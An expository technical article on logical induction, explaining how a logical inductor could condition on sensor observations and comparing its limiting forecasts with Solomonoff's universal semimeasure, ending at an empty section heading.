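# Logical induction for a reasoner that also observes the world

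## Uncertainty about mathematics and uncertainty about the world

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the method and gave an algorithm for it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They dealt almost entirely with mathematics, but remarked that the same algorithm could take in the bits of a webcam image alongside sentences of logic, and left that idea to later work. A reasoner that did this would have to handle uncertainty about both mathematics and the world.

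An example from the paper shows the difference between uncertainty about mathematics and uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The output may depend on an input signal set by a coin toss the person did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the person has never calculated. The person has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but could work out the answer about the digit with enough time, because it follows from what they already know.

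Empirical uncertainty is about how the world is, and only observation can reduce it. Logical uncertainty is about what follows from things already known, and thinking can reduce it without new observations. Most practical questions involve both. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will survive next winter doesn't know what the weather will be, and may also lack the result of a stress calculation that nobody has run.

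### Why ordinary probability has no room for the digit of π

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, works well for the coin. It cannot help with the digit, because the laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, so anyone who obeys this law and is certain that 1+1=2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of B shows that B must have probability 0, so the law rules out any probability between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

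*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains the same difficulty using models, the mathematical structures in which a given set of axioms holds. An assignment of probabilities to sentences obeys the usual laws exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over models. Some sentences hold in one model of arithmetic and fail in another, so the distribution can give them probabilities between 0 and 1. A theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1 from the start. Yet mathematicians have degrees of confidence about questions that the axioms already settle. Yuan's examples are a probability of about 1/10 for each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, and about 1/ln N that some large number N is prime, before anyone has tested it for divisors.

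The classic defense of the laws of probability has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose odds break the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows a single theorem the person doesn't can also construct a sure win, as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990. By that standard, everyone who fails to see all the consequences of their beliefs is irrational. Some writers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed applying the law about implication only after somebody has proved the implication. That doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

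### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. The reasoner trades shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and stands ready to buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means that the reasoner, after a finite amount of thought, gives the sentence a probability of 75%. A computer program must be able to produce the price lists, and in the paper's own algorithm only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any given day.

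The reasoner learns what is true from the deductive process, a growing list of sentences that it takes as established. Formally, the deductive process is a sequence of finite sets D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on, such that a program can compute D_n from n. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition does not require proofs, so any computable list of sentences qualifies if sentences are never removed from it.

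A trader is a strategy for betting against the posted prices. Each day it supplies a rule that takes all the prices so far, including that day's, and returns an order, for instance to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, this order costs 60 cents. The trader must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to write down the rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices.

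The continuity requirement exists because some sentences are about their own prices. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly, buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above, it would trade at every possible price, and no price would settle the market. A trader whose trades change continuously with the price, from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, must make no trade at some price in between.

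Worlds give shares a value before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence of the language. It is plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence in D_n true. This test is deliberately weak, because a reasoner with limited time cannot tell which assignments hide a contradiction. Until the deductive process excludes them, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of π a 7, others make it a 3, and some make it both. The framework allows for logical uncertainty by counting mathematically impossible worlds until a finite amount of deduction has removed them.

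On any day, the value of the trader's holdings in a plausible world is the trader's cash plus $1 for every share whose sentence is true in that world, with sold shares counting as debts. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 10 onward every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after. Its losses never exceed $4.50, and its gains have no limit.

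A sequence of daily price lists satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the prices. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion as a ban on unbounded profit from bounded risk by any polynomial-time trader. Such a trader may still make a limited profit.

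### A trader that needs no opinions

Some traders profit without knowing anything about the subject of the sentences they trade. Suppose φ is priced at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents. If the two prices sum to more than $1, the trader sells one share of each instead.

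As described, this trader jumps between buying and selling, so the continuity rule excludes it. Making its trades proportional to the gap fixes this. Let the gap be s = 1 − P_n(φ) − P_n(not φ), and let the trader buy s shares of each sentence, or sell if s is negative. One share of each costs 1 − s in total and the pair is worth 1, so each pair earns s and the day's profit is s². In the example, s is 0.1 and the profit is one cent. A square is never negative, so the trader never loses money in any plausible world, and its total profit is the sum of the squared gaps. Under the criterion, that sum must stay finite, so the gap must shrink to zero.

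However, the gap need not be zero on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor, even if every price on day 23 is set to zero.

A trader can profit even from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" without proving either φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, although no proof will ever show which shares paid off. The criterion thus constrains the prices of undecidable sentences too.

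Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable price list that no efficient trader can exploit. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that limit their profits. When there is only one trader, its orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees prices at which it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. Such trades cannot profit in any world. The algorithm tries fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the trader's order on day n can gain at most 2^−n dollars, which keeps its total gain over all days below $1.

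The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day and capping how much each can lose. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only needs to set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. The procedure is computable but extremely slow. "Logical Induction" presents it as a theoretical ideal, without claiming that it is practical.

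### What the criterion guarantees

Several properties hold for any algorithm that satisfies the criterion. The first is that the price P_n(φ) of every sentence φ converges to a fixed number as n grows. This number, written P_∞(φ), is the limiting forecast, the price the reasoner would settle on after unlimited thought. If a price kept swinging between two levels forever, a trader could buy at the low level and sell at the high one without end. The limiting forecasts also obey the laws of probability, so they form a single consistent probability distribution, even though the prices on any given day may not.

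Logical inductors learn efficiently computable patterns. If a polynomial-time procedure writes out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, ..., then the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For large n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" will have a price near $1 by day n, perhaps long before the program finishes running on input n.

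When there is no such pattern to find, prices approach long-run frequencies. Suppose that the sentences in an efficiently computable sequence are all decidable and are true with long-run frequency p, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, if extremely remote digits of π cannot be predicted efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents for those digits.

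The last property is non-dogmatism. If the axioms do not refute φ, its limiting price is above 0, and if they do not prove φ, its limiting price is below 1. The proof again uses a trader. It starts with $1, buys a share once the price drops below 50 cents, buys another once the price drops below 25 cents, and keeps halving the threshold in this way. Its purchases total less than $1, so it can never lose more than that. If the price sank to zero, the trader would accumulate shares without limit, each worth $1 in the plausible worlds where φ is true, and such worlds never disappear because nothing refutes φ. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note the practical benefit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which is that a reasoner can easily update on an event it has not ruled out, whereas updating on an event it gives probability 0 can cause problems.

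None of these guarantees gives a usable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to reach good prices. Convergence and non-dogmatism describe the limiting forecasts. The results on patterns and frequencies describe forecasts made on day n, after finite thought, so they come closer to what a working reasoner would need, but they hold only for sufficiently late days.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies another way to estimate unproved mathematical claims, using explicit arguments about the quantity being estimated. It classes this reasoning as deductive, and classes logical induction as inductive because a logical inductor puts more weight on algorithms that have done well so far.

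### Predicting a sequence of observations

Empirical uncertainty has an older formal theory. A Bayesian sequence predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and forecasts the next. It starts with a collection of hypotheses μ_1, μ_2 and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every finite bit string, and it gives each hypothesis a positive weight w_i so that the weights sum to 1. Its own probability for a string x is the weighted average

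ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + …

After seeing x, its forecast that the next bit will be 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Each new bit shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it higher probability. Suppose there are two hypotheses, "every bit is 1" and "every bit is a fair coin toss", each with weight 1/2. Three 1s in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so after three 1s the weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the forecast for another 1 is 17/18.

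The average ξ(x) is never smaller than any single term w_i μ_i(x). The predictor therefore dominates each hypothesis μ_i, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction, w_i, of the probability that μ_i gives it. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's loss is −log p when an event to which it gave probability p occurs. Domination therefore ensures that the predictor's total loss never exceeds that of μ_i by more than log(1/w_i), however long the sequence runs.

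In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every hypothesis that a computer could generate. The result is the universal semimeasure, M. One way to define it uses a universal computer that reads its program bit by bit and prints output bits as it goes. If the program's bits come from fair coin tosses, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k, so strings that some short program can print are much more probable than strings with no short description. For example, a million 1s in a row is far more probable under M than a typical string of the same length.

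M dominates every computable predictor, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any of them by at most a constant. It is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). M is also uncomputable. A machine can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close the approximation is.

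Logical induction borrows Solomonoff's plan of pooling many simple strategies and rewarding those that do well, and its limiting forecasts dominate M. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a complete account of the data, with a probability for every string, whereas a trader may use only one small fact, such as that a sentence and its negation should cost $1 together. Solomonoff's theory also assumes a reasoner with no logical uncertainty, one that knows immediately what each hypothesis implies about the next bit. Logical induction drops that assumption, but the 2016 paper mostly applies it to sentences whose truth a deductive process can establish without observing the world. Its market would work just as well with a share in "the third pixel is bright" as with a share in Goldbach's conjecture, which raises the question of what happens when some of the sentences are reports from a camera.

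## Conditioning on observations

A reasoner can take in data by adding each observation to the deductive process as an axiom. It can also leave the observations out of the deductive process and condition the market's prices on them instead. To forecast the next sensory bit, it then uses the price of that bit conditional on all the sensor readings so far.

An observation atom b_n is a new elementary sentence that is true exactly when the nth sensory bit is 1. The axioms do not contain these atoms, so no string of readings can contradict the axioms. If the first three bits are 1, 0, 1, the reasoner forecasts the fourth by taking the price of b_4 given "b_1 and not b_2 and b_3".

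### Conditional prices

Probability theory defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same ratio for prices:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

If ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, the price of φ given ψ is 20/50 of a dollar, or 40 cents. The conditional price is set to $1 whenever this ratio would exceed 1 or the price of ψ is zero. The cap is necessary because a logical inductor may take a while to learn how "and" works for a particular pair of sentences. In the paper's example, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, so without the cap the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%.

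*Logical Induction* admits that this doesn't inspire much confidence in conditional prices, but it proves a theorem called Closure Under Conditioning (Theorem 4.7.2). A logical inductor is over a theory if its deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory's axioms. If P is a logical inductor over a theory Γ, then its prices conditional on any single sentence ψ form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. The theorem also shows that conditioning the day-n prices on the first n sentences of an infinite list ψ_1, ψ_2, and so on gives a logical inductor over Γ with the whole list added.

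The list must be efficiently computable, meaning the program that writes it out has the same time limit as a trader. Any finite set of observations qualifies, since the program can contain them. A list that takes longer to generate can also qualify if the reasoner conditions on a trivially true sentence on days when the next item isn't ready. This doesn't work for a list that no program can generate.

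### One market for every theory

The theorem makes it possible to start from a market that has no axioms and bring in mathematics by conditioning. Soon after the 2016 paper, its first author, Scott Garrabrant, proposed a version of logical induction designed for this, called a universal inductor. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions, one for each day, over infinite bit strings. If "the nth bit is 1" counts as an elementary sentence, each distribution gives a probability to every logical combination of such sentences. These probabilities must form a logical inductor over the empty deductive process, which never establishes anything.

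An ordinary logical inductor's prices satisfy the laws of probability only in the limit, but a universal inductor's prices satisfy them every day. The price of "b_1 and b_2" therefore never exceeds the price of b_1, so no conditional price exceeds $1 and the cap is not needed. The drawback is that each day's distribution covers infinitely many sentences, whereas the algorithm in the 2016 paper gives a nonzero price to only finitely many.

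One can turn a universal inductor into a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic by using an efficient rule to match each bit with a sentence of arithmetic, then conditioning the day-n distribution on the bits for the theorems that the deductive process has listed by day n. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, gives a logical inductor over ZFC. *what are universal inductors again* adds second-order arithmetic to the examples and bases the method on Theorem 4.7.2. The method can also handle sensor readings by assigning some bits to sentences of arithmetic and others to readings. The reasoner then learns both theorems and readings by conditioning on bits.

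Garrabrant stated the properties of universal inductors without proof, remarking that many of them parallel results in the paper. One property is that the limiting distribution dominates Solomonoff's M. He left open whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. If they do, the limiting probabilities that two such reasoners assign to a finite string would differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string.

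### How little the criterion fixes in advance

A reasoner that conditions on data depends on the probabilities it holds before any data arrive, and the logical induction criterion barely constrains them. For any probability distribution μ over infinite bit strings, any finite list of questions that each concern finitely many bits, and any margin of error, some universal inductor has limiting forecasts that match μ on every question to within that margin. Equivalently, the limits of universal inductors are dense in the space of probability measures under weak convergence. One universal inductor could therefore converge to a probability of 99% that the first bit is 1, another to 1%, and a third could become almost certain that the first thousand bits are all 0.

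The proof adds one more trader to the algorithm that constructs the market. Suppose the target for b_1 is 99 cents. The new trader buys shares of b_1 when the price is below 99 cents and sells when it is above, in proportion to the gap, and it has a much larger budget than the other traders. If b_1 had a probability of 99%, each of these trades would have an expected gain of zero or more. The market's prices keep the trader's gains bounded in every world. Its losses must then be bounded too, because large losses in some worlds and bounded gains in the others would make its expected gain negative. The market is therefore still a logical inductor with the extra trader. If the price of b_1 settled at 98 cents, the trader would buy about a hundredth of a share every day forever, and its gains would grow without limit in the worlds where b_1 is true. Its gains are bounded, so the price must converge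 to 99 cents.

This freedom requires targets strictly between 0 and 1, and it covers only finitely many questions at a time, not whole infinite sequences. Some sequences are so complex that no program can produce them, even by making guesses and revising each guess finitely often. A distribution μ can put all its probability on one such sequence, but the limit of every universal inductor gives that sequence probability 0.

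The criterion therefore puts few constraints on what a reasoner should expect from a new sensor. Two reasoners that both satisfy it can begin with opposite expectations about the first thousand readings, and only the readings can bring their expectations together. How well the readings do this depends on how well conditional prices behave as readings accumulate, which is why the proof of Theorem 4.7.2 matters.

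### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. It converts an efficient trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original prices. Let ψ be the conjunction of all observations up to the current day, and suppose the first trader buys one share of φ at the conditional price. The original market doesn't offer that price, so the second trader instead buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells r shares of ψ, where r is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ.

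With the prices used above, r is 0.4. The copy pays 20 cents for the share of "φ and ψ" and receives 20 cents for selling 0.4 shares of ψ, so the deal costs nothing. If ψ is false, all these shares are worthless and the copy breaks even. If ψ is true, the copy owes 40 cents on the shares it sold and holds a share that is worth $1 if φ is true. It then gains 60 cents if φ is true and loses 40 cents if φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 40 cents.

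Conditional prices are capped at $1, so when "φ and ψ" costs more than ψ, the first trader pays only $1 for φ even though r is above 1. The copy would overpay, so it stops buying. It gives up no profit by doing so, because a share bought at $1 can never make a profit. The rules require its orders to vary continuously with the prices, so it has to phase out its purchases as r rises slightly above 1. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the range of r over which this happens so that the copy falls behind the first trader by at most 2^−n dollars on day n, or $1 over all days.

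Every world that is plausible given the observations is also plausible in the original market, so the copy's possible gains grow without limit if the first trader's do. Its losses need a separate argument, because the original market also counts worlds that contradict the observations. For example, a world might agree with the observations through day 40 and contradict the one from day 41. From day 41 onward, every deal the copy makes depends on a conjunction that is false in this world, so none of them has any value there and the copy's holdings stay at their day-40 value. On day 40 this world was still plausible given the observations, so the first trader's losses in it were bounded, and the copy's losses can be at most $1 greater.

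The list of observations must be efficiently computable because the copy, which runs in polynomial time, has to write out their conjunction ψ each day to specify the shares it orders.

The proof also requires the price of ψ to stay above a positive bound, because the copy has to divide by that price. Traders may divide only by a quantity with a positive lower bound, since otherwise a tiny change in price could cause an enormous change in the order. The bound comes from a theorem called uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are all consistent together with the axioms, then there is a single ε above 0 such that every sentence in the sequence has a limiting price of at least ε. The theorem applies to the growing conjunctions of any computable list of observations, and to those of the infinitely many axioms of ZFC.

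The argument for uniform non-dogmatism uses a family of traders. The kth trader buys at most k + 1 shares, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1), so it cannot lose more than $1. If the prices of the sentences sank toward zero, each trader would eventually buy its maximum number of shares, and in a world where all the sentences are true, the kth trader would profit by at least k dollars. A weighted combination of these traders would exploit the market.

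Uniform non-dogmatism bounds limiting forecasts, but the copy trades at day-n prices. Another theorem extends the bound to the day-n prices of an efficiently computable sequence, so the proof relies on efficient computability here too. The extended bound may fail on finitely many days, so the proof changes the prices on those days, and the market remains a logical inductor.

### Coin flips

Now suppose the sensor reports the flips of a fair coin. With probability 1, the observations meet neither requirement.

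There are only countably many computer programs, and each can generate at most one infinite sequence. A fair coin has probability 0 of producing any particular sequence, so with probability 1 no program generates the flips. The copy then cannot write out the observations so far. It also cannot trade on every string of n flips, because there are 2^n of them on day n, too many for a polynomial-time trader. We could remove this obstacle by changing the definition of a trader so that it can read the observations as they come in.

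The second obstacle remains. On any given day, a universal inductor divides a total probability of 1 among the 2^n possible strings of n flips, so their average probability is 2^−n. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the inductor gives the observed string a probability of 2^(−n/2) or more is at most 2^(−n/2). These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 this happens on only finitely many days. The probability of the observed string tends to 0 whichever universal inductor the reasoner uses, so no fixed floor ε exists. The same calculation applies to the limiting forecasts of any logical inductor.

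A floor that sinks over time would be enough for the division. A trader can write out a number such as 2^(−2n) on day n, and nothing else in the proof depends on how large the floor is. But we lack a theorem that keeps the day-n price above such a floor. The theorem that carries limiting prices over to day-n prices guarantees only that the shortfall shrinks to zero, with no bound on how fast. After 30 flips, the observed string should have a probability of about one in a billion. An error of one in a million would hardly matter for a sentence priced at 50 cents, but it is a thousand times larger than the price this string should have. If the string's price reaches zero, every sentence has a conditional price of $1 by definition, including both "the next flip is heads" and "the next flip is tails".

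Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar problem with trying to get sensible beliefs about mathematics by conditioning M on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. The probabilities M gives to these growing conjunctions tend to 0, so they warn that its conditional probabilities may not be well behaved. Logical inductors avoid the problem for arithmetic because the axioms of arithmetic are computable, but the problem recurs with coin flips.

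This shows only that the argument for Theorem 4.7.2 doesn't cover conditional prices on coin flips, not that those prices do badly. Adding the flips as axioms requires no division. When a flip enters the deductive process, the worlds that disagree with it stop being plausible, however improbable the whole string was. *Logical Induction* (2016) notes in a footnote that one can build a logical inductor with access to randomness by adding a random bit to the market each day, but it omits the construction.

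### When the two methods agree

Conditioning on observations provably leads to the same kind of reasoner as adding them as axioms when the observations are finite in number or form an efficiently computable sequence. The conditional prices then form a logical inductor over the theory with the observations added, so every guarantee that follows from the logical induction criterion holds for both methods.

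The prices themselves can still differ. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic. The first can be any logical inductor, and the second is built to resist traders with much more computing time, enough to work out the truth of each sentence in a certain sequence. Suppose the sentences are about remote digits of π that no polynomial-time method can predict. The first inductor's price on day n for "the nth of these digits is a 7" tends to 10 cents, while the second's approaches $1 when the digit is a 7 and $0 when it isn't. Both satisfy the criterion, so the criterion does not determine day-n forecasts.

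If a stream is computable but takes a long time to compute, the theorem applies if the reasoner waits to use each reading until a program could have computed it. A real sensor delivers its nth reading on day n, and the theorem doesn't cover a reasoner that uses the reading immediately.

The agreement is unproved for a stream that no program can generate, such as coin flips. Conditioning on any fixed number of flips, say 1,000, gives a logical inductor, but that guarantee applies only while the reasoner keeps thinking about the same 1,000 flips after the sensor has stopped. A reasoner with a working sensor adds a new reading to its conditions every day, and Theorem 4.7.2 covers that only if an efficient program could have produced the readings without the sensor.

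## Comparison with Solomonoff induction after unlimited thought

A reasoner that thinks forever before each forecast avoids the trouble with conditional prices on coin flips. Its limiting forecasts form an exact probability distribution, so it can divide by them however small they are.

For a finite bit string x, let P_∞(x) be the limiting forecast that the data begin with x. For example, P_∞(101) is the limiting price of "b_1 and not b_2 and b_3". The axioms don't rule out any string, so non-dogmatism keeps P_∞(x) above 0 for every x. After seeing x, the reasoner forecasts that the next bit is 1 with probability P_∞(x1)/P_∞(x). Solomonoff's predictor does the same division with M, so the two can be compared string by string.

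### How far prices stay from zero

The Occam bounds (Theorem 4.6.4) strengthen non-dogmatism by bounding how close limiting prices can get to 0 and 1. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ, on a fixed universal computer for which no program is the beginning of another. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^−κ(φ) for every φ the axioms do not refute, and P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^−κ(φ) for every φ they do not prove. For example, if the axioms do not refute φ and a 20-bit program can print it, its limiting price is at least about a millionth of C.

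The proof adapts the family of traders behind uniform non-dogmatism. The kth trader buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ, only at prices below 2^−κ(φ)/(k + 1). No program can compute κ(φ), but the trader can search for programs that output φ and use the shortest one found so far. That program's length is at least κ(φ), so the trader never overpays. It spends at most 2^−κ(φ) dollars on each φ, and these amounts sum to at most $1 over all sentences because no program is the beginning of another.

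If no constant C worked, then for every k, the kth trader could again gain k dollars while risking at most $1. A single trader could then copy trader number j · 2^j at a scale of 2^−j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its losses would total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … = $1, while the jth copy alone could gain j dollars, so this trader would exploit the market.

For bit strings, the Occam bound is weaker than it could be. On the string of n 1s, its lower bound 2^−κ tends to 0 as n grows, because only finitely many strings have a program below any given length. M stays above a positive constant on all these strings, because a single program that prints 1s forever adds the same amount to the probability of each. Domination of the Universal Semimeasure (Theorem 4.6.5) gives a stronger bound for P_∞ by showing that there is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every finite string x.

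The kth trader in this proof has a single budget of $1 for all strings, since the sum of M(x) over all strings is infinite and the trader therefore cannot set aside a separate budget for each one. It keeps a lower estimate of each M(x), which it improves by running more programs, and buys shares in "the data begin with x" when their price is below 1/(2(k + 1)) times that estimate. Averaged over M, a share in x is worth M(x) dollars, so every dollar the trader spends buys shares with an average value of at least 2(k + 1) dollars.

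If P_∞ did not dominate M, some string would stay underpriced, and the trader would keep buying it. Eventually the average value of the trader's shares would reach k + 1 dollars, either because it had spent 50 cents or because it had bought enough cheap shares for less. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the shares would be worth at least k + 1 dollars on some stream of data. The axioms refute no stream, so the trader could gain k dollars in a plausible world, and the combination used for the Occam bounds would again exploit the market.

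### A bound on forecasting errors

Domination turns into a bound on errors when the data come from a computable probability distribution μ. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that one can define M as a mixture that gives each hypothesis μ the weight 2^−K(μ). M(x) is therefore at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), up to a constant factor that depends on neither μ nor x. Combining this with Theorem 4.6.5 and taking logarithms gives

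ln( μ(x) / P_∞(x) ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + c

for every string x, where c collects the constants. The left side is the logarithmic loss of P_∞ on x minus that of a forecaster who knows μ.

At step t, let p_t be the true probability of a 1 given the earlier bits and let q_t be the forecast from P_∞. The expected extra loss at that step is

p_t ln(p_t/q_t) + (1 − p_t) ln((1 − p_t)/(1 − q_t)).

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts this at no less than 2(p_t − q_t)². For instance, if p_t is 0.5 and q_t is 0.6, the extra loss is 0.0204 and the lower bound is 0.02. The expected extra losses add up to the expected value of the left side above, so for any number of steps

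Σ E[(p_t − q_t)²] ≤ ½ (K(μ) ln 2 + c).

Suppose a 100-bit program computes μ and P_∞(x) is never below a thousandth of 2^−100 · μ(x). Then K(μ) ln 2 is 69.3 and c is 6.9, so the squared errors sum to at most 38.1 in expectation, however long the sequence runs. At most about 3,800 steps can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't limit when those steps occur, so a long run of good forecasts doesn't rule out a bad one later.

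If μ is deterministic, so that a program fixes every bit, the same inequality bounds the number of mistakes. Whenever P_∞ gives the actual next bit probability 50% or less, its loss is at least ln 2. In the example, this can happen at most 110 times. For random data, Leike and Hutter cite an analogous result about M. If a forecaster who knows μ is expected to make E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most E plus a constant multiple of √E.

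The constant c depends on the logical inductor, and the criterion puts no limit on it. An inductor that expects a thousand 0s at the start might give an initial 1 a probability of 2^−1000. If the first bit were 1, its loss on that bit would be 693, and the bound on the sum of squared errors would grow by about 347. The forecasts would still converge to the truth, since 347 is finite, but the bound would guarantee little about the first few hundred forecasts.

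### What P_∞ allows and M rules out

The domination is strict, because M does not dominate P_∞ (Theorem 4.6.6). For any constant C, some string x has P_∞(x) > C · M(x). The difference appears on strings that encode completions of Peano arithmetic. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Once the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, a completion can be written as an infinite bit string whose nth bit is 1 when the nth sentence belongs to it.

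P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of all strings that encode a completion of arithmetic. A program can list the conditions the bits must satisfy: every theorem has a 1, exactly one of each sentence and its negation has a 1, and "φ and ψ" has a 1 exactly when φ and ψ both do. Each condition concerns finitely many observation atoms, and the conditions are jointly consistent if arithmetic is consistent. Uniform non-dogmatism then gives a single ε > 0 such that, for every n, P_∞ assigns the first n conditions a joint probability of at least ε. The probability that the data satisfy all the conditions is therefore also at least ε.

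M gives probability 0 to the set of completions of Peano arithmetic. M describes programs fed with coin tosses, and Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that such a program has probability 0 of printing a completion. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) recalls a weaker consequence of Gödel's work, that no program can print a completion without coin tosses. That result alone does not rule out a randomized program printing some completion with positive probability. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) calls the set of completions "negligible".

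Garrabrant and colleagues sketch an elementary proof that depends on approximating M from below. Suppose M gave the completions a probability of 10%. The total probability of their k-bit beginnings falls toward 10% as k grows, so for some k it is at most 12%. A program can contain the list of beginnings for that k, because the list is finite.

To answer a question about the nth sentence, the program improves its lower estimates of M until it has found 8% of probability on strings that start with one of the listed beginnings and are at least n bits long. It will eventually find this much because the completions alone account for 10%. It then answers "yes" if at least half of the probability it has found lies on strings whose nth bit is 1, and "no" otherwise.

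Suppose the nth sentence is a theorem and the program answers "no". At least 4% of the probability then lies on strings whose nth bit is 0, none of which is a completion. The listed beginnings have at most 12% in total, so at most 8% remains for the completions, which contradicts the assumed 10%. By the same arithmetic, the program cannot answer "yes" to a sentence that the axioms refute. It would therefore answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.

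No program can halt on every sentence and answer "yes" to all theorems of Peano arithmetic and "no" to all sentences it refutes. If such a program existed, we could build a machine that asks it about the sentence "this machine outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Peano arithmetic can prove what any halting machine outputs, because a proof can follow the machine's steps. If the program answers "yes", the machine outputs 0, so the sentence is refutable and the answer should have been "no". If it answers "no", the machine outputs 1, so the sentence is a theorem and the answer should have been "yes".

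The proof fails for P_∞ because it relies on lower estimates that never have to come down. Once a program has found that M gives the wrong strings at least 4%, that bound holds permanently. A logical inductor's price for the same strings can rise to 4% one day and fall to 1% later, so a vote based on one day's prices doesn't establish how the vote would go in the limit.

For a reasoner with a camera, the strictness of P_∞'s dominance over M matters less than it may seem. If the data come from a computable distribution, the expected total losses of M and P_∞ are each at most a constant above that of a forecaster who knows the distribution, so they differ from each other by at most a constant. P_∞ can have an unlimited advantage only when the data don't come from a computable distribution, as with a sensor that reports, sentence by sentence, which sentences belong to some completion of arithmetic.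 On that stream, the total loss of P_∞ is at most ln(1/ε) more than that of a forecaster who starts with the same probabilities and also knows that the stream encodes a completion, where ε is the probability P_∞ initially gives to the stream encoding one.

### Feeding theorems to Solomonoff's predictor

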